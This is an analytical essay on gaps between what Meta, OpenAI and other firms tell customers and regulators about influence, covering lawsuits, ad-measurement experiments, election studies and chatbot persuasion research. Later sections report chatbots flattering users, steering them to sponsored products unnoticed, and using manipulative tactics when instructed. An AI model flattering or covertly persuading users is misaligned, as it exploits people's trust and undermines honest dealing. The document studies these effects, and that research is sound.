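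In 2025 Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director, told a Senate subcommittee that the company had identified when teenagers felt worthless or helpless and shared this with advertisers. Meta said her testimony was false. If she is right, Facebook's 2017 denial was untrue, but proving this would require records of actual ad campaigns.

### Frances Haugen's complaints

Frances Haugen, a product manager who left Facebook in 2021, copied thousands of pages of internal documents and gave them to the Wall Street Journal and Congress. Her lawyers also filed at least eight complaints with the SEC, arguing that Facebook had misled investors. In each, they compared the company's public statements with its internal documents. Coleman made a similar comparison in his study of oil companies, but both sets of documents he used were public.

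The best-known documents were about Instagram and teenage girls. On one slide, researchers wrote that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teen girls. In March 2021 Zuckerberg had told Congress that, in the research he had seen, using social apps to connect with people could benefit mental health. These statements could both be true, since an app can help some users and harm others, but legislators heard only about the benefits.

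Facebook replied that the figure of one in three applied only to girls who already said they had body image problems. For example, if 60 of every 100 girls had such problems, the figure would represent 20 of the 100, not 33. The company added that on 11 of the 12 issues in the survey, all except body image, girls who struggled with an issue were more likely to say that Instagram helped than that it hurt.

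Facebook also argued that the research was exploratory. In notes on the slides, it wrote that the methods were not suited to statistical estimates or to testing cause and effect. That is a fair objection to using the slides as proof of harm, because a girl who says an app makes her feel worse may be mistaken about the cause. It is a weaker answer to the charge that Facebook knew of a possible problem, because its managers had been warned, even if the evidence was uncertain.

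In another complaint, Haugen alleged that Facebook had exaggerated its reach by not telling advertisers and investors how many of its accounts were duplicates or how far use among young Americans had fallen. If she was right, advertisers were paying for a smaller audience than they believed. The SEC's receipt of these complaints does not show whether the allegations were true.

### "Addictive" under oath

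*Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that state attorneys general investigated Meta after the Journal's articles, and that 29 states sued the company in 2023. Individuals, school districts and New Mexico brought their own cases. When the first of these reached trial in 2026, jurors heard Meta's executives answer questions about addiction under oath. Knowingly lying in such testimony is a crime, which gives witnesses a reason to tell the truth.

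Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, told a Los Angeles court in February that "clinical addiction" differs from "problematic use", which he described as using something more than you feel good about. In a deposition that a New Mexico jury watched in March, Mark Zuckerberg said people sometimes use "addictive" colloquially, but "it's not how I think they work" (Lee, 2026, *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’*).

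Researchers inside the company had taken up the same question in 2018. Duffy reports in *Facebook researchers previously proposed studying whether features were ‘addictive,’ documents show* that they proposed a public audit of features such as autoplay, notifications about likes and endless feeds. They hypothesised that some features could "promote frequent, automatic, undesired behaviors" and leave people feeling dependent on checking Facebook. In a separate document about communications, staff listed the chance to "preempt any regulations" as a reason for the audit and a possible loss of engagement as a drawback. Facebook never carried out the audit. Meta says it did other research on the subject and that this informed its parental controls and default settings for teenagers.

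Mosseri's distinction predates the trial. The researchers also wrote that no medically defined Facebook addiction disorder existed, and they chose to study use that people found hard to control. Their proposal is therefore consistent with a denial of clinical addiction. It is harder to reconcile with Zuckerberg's answer, because the researchers suspected that Facebook's features were fuelling "colloquial" experiences of feeling addicted. However, the proposal records a suspicion rather than a finding, and it is evidence of what Zuckerberg believed only if it reached him.

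The company did publish some of its research, including a May 2019 survey of 20,000 Facebook users. About 3% of those in the United States reported problematic use, defined as feeling a lack of control and having trouble with sleep, work or relationships because of Facebook. Rates were highest among teenagers and young adults. The study weakens the argument that Meta hid the whole problem, but also makes it harder for Meta to describe the problem as a figure of speech.

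### Goals for teenagers' time

Goals are better evidence of a company's intentions than a researcher's hypothesis, because managers use them to direct work. Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* reports that in a 2015 email, Zuckerberg set a goal of increasing the time users spent by 12% in 2016. The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’* describes a later trial in Oakland, where the exhibits included an internal email from 2016 that gave the overall company goal as "teen time spent". The article takes its title from an internal study of children aged roughly 10 to 12, which the states also showed the court.

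Zuckerberg conceded in his deposition that time spent had been a major goal, including for teenagers, but said that Meta had focused on other metrics since about 2017. In Los Angeles, a lawyer challenged him over what he had told Congress about addiction. The dates matter because a goal from 2015 would contradict a statement that Meta never had goals for time spent, but not a statement that it has none now.

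George Volichenko, who worked on Instagram's well-being team in 2022 and 2023, testified that his team wanted reminders to take a break to be on by default for younger teenagers, because few people turn such features on themselves. Managers refused. "The tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable," he said, referring to how long and how often people use the products (Ortutay (2026), in *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief’s frustration over safety feature*). Meta turned the feature on by default for teenagers in 2024.

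If Volichenko's account is right, Meta still cared about time spent after it stopped setting goals for it. Zuckerberg's statement could still be literally true, because refusing to let time spent fall is different from ordering staff to raise it. A time-spent goal also doesn't show that an app is addictive. Television producers want people to keep watching too, and a 12% rise in total time could come from 12% more users, with nobody using the app for longer. Zuckerberg's explanation in Los Angeles was that people use Instagram more when they find it valuable.

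### One survey, two accounts

Meta's most general reply is that its opponents choose the worst documents. At the Oakland trial, both sides quoted the same survey. The states highlighted the one in five teenagers who felt worse after using the apps, while Meta pointed to the 41% who felt positive. The two figures aren't misleading when presented together, but a juror who saw only one would get a very different idea of the results. Both figures are based on how teenagers said they felt, and the survey had no comparison group of teenagers who had stayed off the apps.

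Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who later advised Instagram on well-being, had found a different mismatch, between the prevalence of harmful material that Meta reported and the harm that users described in his research. He wrote about this gap in an email to Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer. In a 2021 survey of 13- to 15-year-olds, 27% said they had witnessed bullying on Instagram in a single week, and 13% said they had received unwanted sexual advances.

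Both figures can be right, because a tiny share of posts can reach many people, as the Russian posts did. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 posts contains bullying and that a teenager sees 300 posts a week. If the bullying is spread evenly, then:

Chance of seeing at least one such post = 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ = 26%

To use invented numbers, a company could therefore report a prevalence of 0.1% while a quarter of its teenage users saw bullying every week. These figures concern exposure to harm rather than influence, but Béjar's email is the kind of internal document that matters most for both. In it, he explained to a named executive, Cox, why the public figure gave an incomplete picture, so from then on Cox had reason to know that the figure needed explaining.

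### What the courts decided

In March 2026 the Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and by Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in harming one user, a 20-year-old woman identified as KGM, who had used their platforms since childhood. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Her lawyers had focused on design features because a federal law, Section 230, shields platforms from liability for what their users post. A "substantial factor" need not be the only cause, and the verdict doesn't settle whether social media is clinically addictive or whether the executives' testimony was accurate. The judge refused to order a new trial. Meta appealed in July, and Google said it would too.

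The New Mexico child-safety case was more relevant to whether companies give inconsistent accounts, because the state accused Meta of misleading the public about dangers it knew of. *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567 million* (Maruf, 2026) reports that in March a jury found Meta liable on all counts, including wilfully engaging in "unfair and deceptive" practices, and set a penalty of $375 million. But the state's allegations covered child sexual exploitation as well as addiction, so the verdict is not specifically a finding that Meta lied about how its apps influence users.

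In August the judge in that case ruled that Meta was a public nuisance and ordered it to pay $567 million towards children's mental health, bringing the total to $942 million (Moon, 2026, *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million in New Mexico*). He declined to order changes to Meta's algorithm, which he thought would probably violate the constitutional right to free speech and Section 230. Meta says it will appeal.

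The states' case in Oakland ended in a settlement on 26 August, eight days after the trial began and before Zuckerberg testified. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) gives a maximum of $17 billion over ten years, while PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) cites court exhibits for a maximum of $17.2 billion. Meta (2026) told investors that the total was about $18 billion, of which about $5.3 billion is payable only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits and pay matching sums. By those figures, about $12.7 billion doesn't depend on Meta's competitors.

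Under the settlement, Meta must limit under-18s to two hours a day and block them overnight by default, and only a parent can lift these limits. The judge signed the consent judgment the same day. Meta may not make false or misleading statements about its safety features, and an independent auditor will check its compliance. Neither Meta nor California announced any admission of wrongdoing. Virginia's attorney general said that Meta had "intentionally deceived the public", but this remains an allegation because the settlement ended the trial before a verdict. Agreeing to time limits doesn't concede that the apps are addictive, since the limits may cost Meta less than losing in court. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) notes that thousands of similar suits by individuals and school districts continue.

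The largest penalty came from a case that had little to do with influence. In September a different New Mexico jury found that Facebook had deceived users about how it protected their data and misled the public about its investigations of outside app developers. The case arose after Cambridge Analytica obtained data from about 87 million profiles. The state had also made claims about content moderation, but *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections* (Schuettler, 2026) reports that jurors found no proof of false statements about removing harmful content.

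On 21 October a judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for more than 43 million violations, or about $580 each. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion* (2026) describes the liability as covering both privacy and content moderation. Facebook could have deceived users about their data even if Cambridge Analytica's ads had no effect on anyone's vote. Meta says it will appeal.

### Lawsuits against chatbot makers

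The lawsuits against chatbot makers are newer, and much of what they have made public comes from complaints. Plaintiffs write a complaint before discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents, so it usually contains few of the defendant's internal documents. Unlike Meta's opponents, however, these plaintiffs often have a full record of the chatbot's messages to the user.

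In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that it designed ChatGPT to encourage psychological dependence. According to their complaint, OpenAI's automated systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. In an amended complaint, the family alleged that OpenAI had relaxed its rules on conversations about suicide to keep users engaged.

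OpenAI denied that it had caused his death. It argued that he had broken its terms of use, that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and that the complaint quoted his chats without their full context. If the family's count is accurate, OpenAI's software had detected signs of danger, but that doesn't show that any employee knew about them. Establishing that would require records of who saw the flags and what they decided. The alleged motive for relaxing the rules also needs internal evidence, because a company might let a chatbot keep talking to a distressed person because it believes refusing would be worse.

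Some evidence about OpenAI's goals has come from journalists instead. The New York Times reported in November 2025 on a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI had withdrawn that April because it flattered users. In internal tests, people who used this version were more likely to come back each day. OpenAI released it even though staff who checked its tone had found it too sycophantic. The newspaper also reported that in October the head of ChatGPT had set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

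Two months before that goal, OpenAI had told the public that it did not measure ChatGPT's success by time spent or clicks. The goal does not necessarily contradict this, because daily users and time spent are different measures, and OpenAI said in the same post that it paid attention to whether people returned. The test result is more revealing because it suggests that OpenAI had evidence that a change in the chatbot's manner affected how often people used it, which is an influence on behaviour even if each visit was short.

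The best-known case against Character.AI ended before a trial could make the company's internal documents public. In January 2026, Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle with the mother of a 14-year-old in Florida and with several other families. Character.AI's free-speech defence did not depend on what its staff knew about its chatbots' effects on users.

The New Mexico child-safety case has also brought out documents about Meta's chatbots. Reuters reported in January 2026 on internal messages in which Meta's safety staff objected to romantic chatbots for minors. Meta accused the state of cherry-picking. The messages show that staff foresaw a risk, but they do not show how the chatbots affected the teenagers who used them.

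### Who chooses the documents

Large companies produce so many documents that a lawyer can find damaging ones at almost any of them. If staff exchanged a million messages about a product and only 1 in 10,000 called it addictive, the plaintiffs would still have 100 exhibits, enough to fill days of a trial. An outsider would need a random sample of the other messages to judge whether those 100 were typical, and neither side in a lawsuit has much reason to provide one. Regulators can sometimes demand records without suing, which at least lets someone other than the opposing lawyers choose what to ask for.

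An individual employee's words need the same caution. In one internal chat, Meta researchers wrote, "IG is a drug… we're basically pushers". This could have been a considered judgment or a bitter joke, and it wasn't the company's position. Jurors in Oakland also saw a passage about regulation that included "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine." Francesco Fogu, a design director at Instagram, repeatedly said he did not remember whether he wrote it. A decision by someone with authority, such as the refusal to turn on the break feature, is better evidence of what the company wanted than a vivid phrase from an employee without authority.

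Internal documents can be written for outsiders too. Volichenko testified to hearing that Instagram's well-being team existed mainly to protect Meta in future lawsuits. If others at the company thought so, some of its research may have been written for a court to read, and would be little more candid than a public statement. Companies can also avoid creating evidence by not surveying their users about harm. A company that does survey them will have embarrassing results for a court to find, so a regulator who compared companies by their documents alone could end up punishing it instead of one that never asked.

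## Experiments that measure how much users are influenced

Experiments can show which of two conflicting accounts of a system's influence is closer to the truth. Platforms routinely run them on online ads, and the results suggest that many claims to customers overstate the ads' effect, though the ads do have some. Experiments on political opinions have found that altering social media feeds changes opinions little, while conversations with chatbots change them considerably.

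### How a holdout test works

In a holdout test, a platform randomly chooses some of the people an advertiser wants to reach and never shows them the ad. Because the choice is random, if purchases differ between this control group and the rest by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from the ad.

*A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) describes how Facebook chooses which ads to show the control group. Advertisers bid in an automatic auction each time there is space for an ad. If the ad being tested wins the space for someone in the control group, Facebook shows that person the runner-up ad instead. The control group therefore sees what everyone would have seen if the campaign had never run.

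One of their 15 experiments tested a retailer's two-week ad campaign in 2015 and covered 25.5 million users. Among people eligible to see the ad, 0.045% bought something online, compared with 0.033% of the control group, a lift of 38%. But only 37% of the eligible people saw the ad, and the others couldn't have been influenced by it. Dividing the difference between the groups by 0.37 gives a rise of about 0.033 percentage points among those who saw it. Of these people, 0.079% bought something, so about 0.046% would have done so without the ad, a lift of 73% (95% confidence interval 49% to 103%).

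To protect the advertisers, the researchers multiplied all these purchase rates by a number they didn't disclose. This leaves the lift unchanged but hides the true percentage-point rise, so a regulator reading the paper couldn't work out how many extra people bought something.

### Why other methods overstate the effect

An advertiser without a control group might compare people who saw the ad with eligible people who didn't. In the retailer's campaign, the second group bought at a rate of 0.025%, so this comparison gives a lift of 216%, about three times the real one. (The paper prints 316%, which is the ratio of the two rates rather than the rise.)

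Much of that gap would have existed without the ad. People who use Facebook heavily see more ads and may also shop more online, and Facebook's software targets people who are likely to buy. Attribution has the same problem, because it credits the ad with purchases by people the software targeted because they were already likely to buy.

Statistical adjustments for age, sex, past activity and other characteristics helped in the retailer's case but failed badly in others. In one campaign the true lift was 2.4%, and the closest adjusted estimate was 1,306%. Only 6.6% of eligible people had seen that ad, so the software could be very selective in choosing the likeliest buyers. In half of the studies, every method Gordon and colleagues used gave an estimated rise in purchases that was wrong by a factor of three. Most of the errors were overestimates.

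*Close Enough?* repeated the exercise with 663 Facebook experiments and more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user. The table shows the median lift from the experiments and from two methods that estimate lift without a control group. The first uses machine learning to correct for differences between people who saw the ad and people who didn't. The second compares groups of people who were about equally likely to see it.

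| Outcome | Experiment | Machine-learning correction | Comparison of similar groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page views and similar steps | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Adding to a basket and similar steps | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Purchases and similar outcomes | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Few advertisers have data this good, so their own estimates are unlikely to be better. The 5% figure is also the best available estimate of how much a typical large Facebook campaign raised purchases at the time, although it covers only advertisers who chose to run an experiment.

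The table also shows that the measured effect depends heavily on which outcome is measured. In one of the 2015 campaigns, people who saw the ad were about 16 times as likely to visit a particular page, a lift of 1,517%, but their purchases rose by only 1.3%, which was indistinguishable from zero. Few people would have found the page without an ad, but existing customers already knew how to buy.

### Why a test can miss a real effect

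Experiments avoid these biases, but they need very large numbers of people. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 experiments in which large US retailers and financial firms spent a total of $2.8 million on ads. A typical retailer's campaign cost 14 cents per person. At a 50% profit margin, the campaign had to raise sales by 35 cents per person to earn a 25% return.

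Detecting those 35 cents is hard because purchases vary so much. Average sales were $7 per person during the campaign, with a standard deviation of $75, since most people bought nothing and a few spent a lot. The strength of the evidence depends on

t = √(N/2) × (effect / standard deviation)

where N is the number of people in each group. With a million people in each, t is √500,000 × (0.35/75), or 3.3, comfortably above the threshold of 1.65 that Lewis and Rao used. With 100,000 in each, it is 1.04 on average, and the experiment would fail to detect this profitable campaign 74% of the time.

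A company that tells a regulator it found "no significant effect" may have run a test too small to detect one. Gordon and colleagues measured purchases in 14 Facebook ad campaigns. Six produced no significant increase at the usual 5% level, but some of those ads may have worked. The upper end of the confidence interval is the useful number, because it shows how large an effect the test could have missed.

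Advertisers can be just as uncertain. The published version of *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) reports that the median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. An estimated return of 20% could then easily mean a loss of 30% or a gain of 70%. If a customer has only this evidence, a seller can claim almost any return with little risk that the customer will disprove it.

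Lewis and Rao also use a simple example to show why targeting makes an ad's effect hard to measure. If an ad costs half a cent to show and each extra sale earns $30, it breaks even by persuading 1 person in 6,000 to buy. They calculate that if people who see the ad are 10% more likely to buy anyway than people who don't, the resulting bias is 600 times as large as the ad's effect. That holds only if 10% means ten percentage points. If it means that a purchase rate of 1% becomes 1.1%, the bias is six times the effect, which is still enough to make the comparison useless.

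### What platforms reported in 2025 and 2026

The size of the exaggeration differs between platforms and methods. *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2026) compared 2,226 results from Meta experiments, each measuring one outcome of one campaign, with a standard form of attribution. This method credits an ad with a purchase if the buyer clicked on the ad in the previous seven days. On average, it credited ads with 1.33 purchases or other actions for every one they caused.

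Attribution exaggerated effects less than the Facebook comparisons of viewers and non-viewers would suggest, probably because it counts only people who clicked. It ranked campaigns well, so an advertiser could use it to choose between two ads. But in 12–20% of cases, an advertiser judging whether a campaign was worth the money would have made a different decision using attribution than using the experiment. The data come from late 2019 and early 2020. One of the three researchers works for Meta, and the other two hold positions at Amazon.

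TikTok staff found a larger gap in ads that TikTok itself buys to attract new users. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Attributed, But Not Incremental*, define the share of credited users who would have joined anyway as

C = 1 − (users the ads brought in / users credited to the ads)

In the eight comparisons published in detail, attribution overstated the number of new users the ads brought in by between 179% and 334%. In two of them the overstatement was 214%, which means the system credited the ads with 314 new users for every 100 they brought in, and 68% of the credited users would have joined anyway. As the customer, TikTok had good reason to want accurate figures, which makes the result more credible than a seller's figures. But the company withheld the average error over all 18 rounds of experiments as commercially sensitive.

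Meta argues that attribution undervalues its ads. PPC Land's *Meta's suite of truth framework rewrites how advertisers measure ad impact* (2025) describes a Meta white paper based on 307 studies by 54 advertisers. At the median, attribution missed 31% of the purchases and other actions that experiments showed Meta had caused, so advertisers would have had to multiply their attribution figures by about 1.45 to match the experiments. Meta says this happens because someone may see an ad on Instagram, search for the product later and click on a search ad, which gets all the credit.

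This can be consistent with the finding that attribution exaggerates, because the comparisons use different systems. A company that sees only clicks on its own ads will claim some purchases that would have happened anyway, while an advertiser that credits only the last click on any website will sometimes credit the wrong company. Meta benefits if advertisers believe it deserves more credit, and it is unclear whether its 54 advertisers were typical.

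Sellers can also report very different results without saying anything false, depending on how they count. Kellogg Insight reports on nearly 600 campaigns with the supermarket company Albertsons in 2023 and 2024. Four defensible choices of method, such as whether an ad gets credit for sales of the whole brand or only of the product it shows, changed the reported return by an average of 63%. Some figures may also be wrong in ways that advertisers can't check. *Beyond Last-Click* (2025) points out that advertisers often rely on each platform's own record of when a click happened, so a platform could report a later time and take the credit. Forrester's *Meta’s Recent Shops Ads Controversy Reinforces The Need For Transparency* describes a whistleblower's allegation that Meta inflated the results of its Shops ads by counting taxes and shipping as revenue.

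Advertisers sometimes check platforms' figures with a marketing mix model, which estimates the effect of ads from changes in spending and sales over time. PPC Land (2026) describes a simulation by Niklas Heusch of the retailer Zalando in which search ads returned 4.20 times their cost. A standard model estimated 10.61, partly because companies spend more when they already expect sales to rise. After Heusch added four simulated regional experiments, a different method estimated 4.14. A company could publish the higher figure believing it was correct, even without access to a platform's dashboard.

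### Do critics repeat the sales pitch?

The historian of technology Lee Vinsel uses the word "criti-hype" for criticism that feeds on an industry's hype and adds to it. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* quotes at length from a 2021 essay in which Vinsel complains about critics who keep the industry's picture of extraordinary change and just replace the benefits with risks. Tim Hwang, a former Google policy employee, made a related economic argument in *Subprime Attention Crisis* (2020). He compared online ads to the mortgages behind the 2008 crash because buyers of both couldn't see how little many of them were worth.

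In *Mark Zuckerberg announces mind-control ray (again)*, the writer Cory Doctorow (2025) argues that Zuckerberg's promise to Meta's investors that AI will make devastatingly effective ads repeats a claim Facebook has made for years, and that critics helped sell that claim by treating it as true. In a 2020 talk, which EFF (2020) summarises, Doctorow called such criticism "a kind of backhanded compliment", since it presents mediocre monopolists as evil geniuses. On this view, if a company tells customers that its system is powerful and tells a regulator that it isn't, the claim to customers is probably the false one.

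The advertising experiments support much of this. They found a median lift in purchases of about 5%, which is far from mind control, and attribution methods often overstate even that effect. In 2017, senators who used the platforms' marketing as evidence of Russian influence made the mistake Vinsel describes.

But many randomised tests of online ads found real effects, so the objection goes too far if it becomes a claim that the ads don't work. On his blog, Pluralistic, Doctorow cites Procter & Gamble, which stopped spending $100 million a year on online ads and saw no drop in sales. This is weaker evidence than a randomised test, because the company may have cut its least effective ads, and sales might have risen if it had kept them.

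We also can't infer much from weak advertising results about whether a company can keep teenagers scrolling. Ad experiments measure purchases and visits, but Meta's internal goals for teenagers concerned time spent. Doctorow and Vinsel's argument is a reason to ask for measurements of the effect on time spent too, since evidence that one claim is exaggerated doesn't show that every worry about the company is exaggerated.

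### The 2020 election studies

The best evidence on social media and political opinions comes from experiments that Meta ran with outside academics around the 2020 US presidential election. Meta paid for the research but not for the academics' time, and the academics had the final say over the papers' conclusions. The researchers repeatedly surveyed people who had agreed to take part and recorded what those people saw.

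| What changed | Participants | Duration | Main findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first instead of Meta's ranking | 23,391 on Facebook, 21,373 on Instagram | 3 months | Less time on the platforms; no significant change in polarisation or political knowledge |
| About a third less content from like-minded sources | 23,377 on Facebook | 3 months | No measurable change in polarisation or other political attitudes |
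| Paid to leave the platform | 19,857 on Facebook, 15,585 on Instagram | 6 weeks | Less political participation, mostly online; polarisation and turnout almost unchanged |
| No political ads | 36,906 on Facebook, 25,925 on Instagram | 6 weeks | No detectable change in turnout, knowledge, polarisation or views of the candidates |

The participant numbers include the comparison groups, who kept their usual feeds or, in the third experiment, stayed off the platform for only a week.

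The last experiment, which Allcott and colleagues published in 2025, is the closest test of what Facebook had told political campaigns. It offers no support for a claim like "triggering a landslide". But because it removed every side's ads at once, it could have missed an effect of one candidate's ads that an opponent's ads cancelled out. Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) tested a one-sided $8.9 million social media campaign against Donald Trump on 2 million voters. They found no average effect on turnout, but there were signs of a small rise among people leaning towards Joe Biden and a small fall among those leaning towards Trump.

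These results don't prove that Zuckerberg was right in 2016 to call Facebook's influence on the election a crazy idea. When Allcott and colleagues (2024) paid people to leave Facebook, they found that leaving may have reduced votes for Trump, though the result missed the significance threshold they had set in advance. Facebook's own researchers also helped to show that the site could affect voting, in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond and colleagues, 2012). The experiment tested a message on the day of the 2010 congressional elections that showed users which of their friends had voted. People who saw it were about 0.4 percentage points more likely to vote than people who saw no message. Bond and colleagues estimated that it produced 340,000 extra votes, most of them from friends of the people who saw it.

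When the first papers appeared in July 2023, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that they added to research showing little evidence that key features of its platforms alone cause harmful polarisation or meaningfully affect political attitudes. That fairly describes what the experiments measured, but the results don't support a broader denial of influence. Each experiment changed the feeds of a few thousand people for a few weeks or months, late in a campaign when many had made up their minds. None could show the effect of a whole country using the same ranking system for a decade while newspapers and politicians adapt to it.

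In the first experiment, people also spent substantially less time on the platforms when the newest posts replaced Meta's ranking, a result that Clegg's summary left out. The ranking may have little effect on political opinions over three months, but the lawsuits about teenagers concern its effect on how long people stay.

Researchers later questioned whether the ranked feed in this experiment was typical of Meta's. Guess and colleagues (2023), who ran the experiment, found that people whose feeds showed the newest posts first saw more content from untrustworthy sources, which suggested that Meta's ranking protected people from it. But Meta had introduced emergency measures around the election to limit misinformation. In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Bagchi and colleagues reported that users' exposure to misinformation had fallen by at least 24% while these measures were in place. People in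 the comparison group therefore saw a ranked feed with less misinformation than usual. This undermines any claim that the ranking normally protects people from misinformation. It weakens the finding on polarisation less, though nobody knows whether Meta's ordinary ranking would have given the same result.

Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed as an independent observer, judged the research trustworthy but called it "independence by permission". The academics controlled the conclusions but relied on Meta's staff to process the data and tell them what data existed.

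### Chatbots that argue

A chatbot can answer a person's particular objections, which a feed or an ad can't do. Two large studies published in December 2025 measured how much difference this makes in politics.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, published in *Science* by Hackenburg and colleagues, reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 AI models that tried to change their minds, and then rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The most persuasive setup moved people by about 16 points on average. Conversation was 41–52% more persuasive than a written message from the same kind of model. When the researchers contacted some participants a month later, 36–42% of the effect remained.

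A model's persuasiveness depended more on how developers trained and instructed it than on its size or whether it had personal information about the user. Training for persuasion increased persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and the choice of instructions by as much as 27%. The methods that made models more persuasive worked largely by getting them to make more factual claims, but they also made those claims less accurate. A developer that says it doesn't build personal profiles of users for persuasion has therefore ruled out one of the less effective methods.

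In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*, Lin and colleagues randomly assigned about 2,300 Americans to talk with a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. The 3.9-point shift was roughly four times the effect earlier studies had measured for video ads. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

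These experiments show how much chatbots can change people's opinions when instructed to persuade, but not how much they usually do. The researchers paid people to take part in a political discussion that many would otherwise never start or would quickly leave, and measured stated opinions rather than votes. Suppose a chatbot moves people by 10 points, 40% of the effect lasts until election day, and 5% of voters have such a conversation. The average shift among all voters is then 10 × 0.40 × 0.05, or 0.2 points, but it could rise quickly if more people used the chatbot for politics.

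### Sponsored products in chatbot answers

Shopping experiments measure something closer to the influence that chatbot companies might sell. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers randomly made a fifth of the books "sponsored", so people who ignored the promotion would have picked one about 20% of the time. Of the people who saw ordinary sponsored placements in search results, 22.4% picked a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of those who used a chatbot that tried to persuade them. Most people in the latter group didn't notice that the chatbot was steering them. Labelling the books as sponsored made no significant difference.

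An effect this large would justify a bold sales pitch, but it applies to a format in which the chatbot promotes products in its own answers, much like the paid placements Walmart has tested in its assistant. OpenAI keeps ads separate from ChatGPT's answers, so the 61.2% figure can't be used to estimate how well its current ads work. It does show how much more effective ads might become if OpenAI dropped that separation. The experiment also involved a single low-stakes choice, and people may be harder to influence when they are spending a lot of their own money or have used the same assistant long enough to distrust it.

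Labelling ads may affect users' trust more than their choices. In an earlier experiment with 179 people, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that participants struggled to notice ads inside a chatbot's answers and rated answers with unlabelled ads more highly. Once they learned about the ads, they found them manipulative. A company that tells a regulator its sponsored answers are harmless because they are labelled would need evidence that the labels change what people buy.

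### Developers' own tests

Developers have tested how persuasive their own models are. In 2024, Anthropic had 3,832 people rate a claim before and after reading an argument for it, and found that its Claude 3 Opus model's arguments were about as persuasive as arguments written by people. OpenAI treated persuasion as one of four risks to track under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it adopted in 2023 for deciding whether a model is safe to release. It rated GPT-4o "medium" for persuasion in 2024. The model's articles were not more persuasive than professional writers' overall, but they did better in 3 of 12 comparisons. In another test, human judges compared models' replies with posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. OpenAI placed several of its models at about the 80th to 90th percentile of the human writers.

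In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks. The revised framework covers risks of severe harm that are measurable, new, and either sudden or irreversible. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through other measures, including its rules for model behavior, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The decision is not an influence denial, because OpenAI did not say its models couldn't persuade people.

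The change is reasonable in some ways, since a test of one written argument reveals little about what happens when millions of people use a chatbot, and rules against misuse may do more good than a score. But critics thought OpenAI was wrong to drop the category. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on technology and the media, told *Fortune* that the decision ignored how dangerous persuasion could be for children, people who know little about AI, and people in authoritarian countries. The framework's criteria also suit sudden disasters better than gradual influence, which could do serious harm without causing any single event that the company would recognise as severe. Dropping the category also removed a commitment to measure persuasion before each major release. OpenAI started selling ads in ChatGPT less than a year later, though there is no public evidence that the two decisions were connected.

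Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework for severe risks in September 2025. In 2026, its researchers published *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a study of 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Participants discussed public policy, money or health with an AI model, and the researchers compared them with people who received information without a chatbot. When instructed to manipulate, the model used manipulative tactics and changed some participants' beliefs and behaviour. The results varied by subject and country, so a weak effect on health decisions doesn't rule out a stronger one on financial decisions.

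The DeepMind researchers also found that the number of manipulative tactics a model used did not reliably predict how much it influenced people. A developer can therefore report a drop in its chatbot's use of these tactics to a regulator as progress, even if users are just as likely to change their minds.

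## What frontier AI companies tell investors and what they tell regulators

A *frontier AI company* develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. It earns money from what those models can do, and influencing users is only part of that. Greater capability makes the company more valuable to investors, but it may also lead a government to restrict the models. A few of these companies' statements lean toward the pattern seen in advertising, describing powerful systems to investors and modest ones to regulators. But some of these companies also tell governments that their products could cause a catastrophe, which an advertising platform has little reason to do.

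### OpenAI and the EU AI Act, 2022 to 2023

In September 2022, two months before releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI sent EU officials a seven-page white paper on the draft AI Act. In June 2023, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) described documents about the company's lobbying that TIME magazine had obtained through freedom of information requests. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote of ChatGPT's predecessor, though it added that people could use GPT-3 in high-risk ways.

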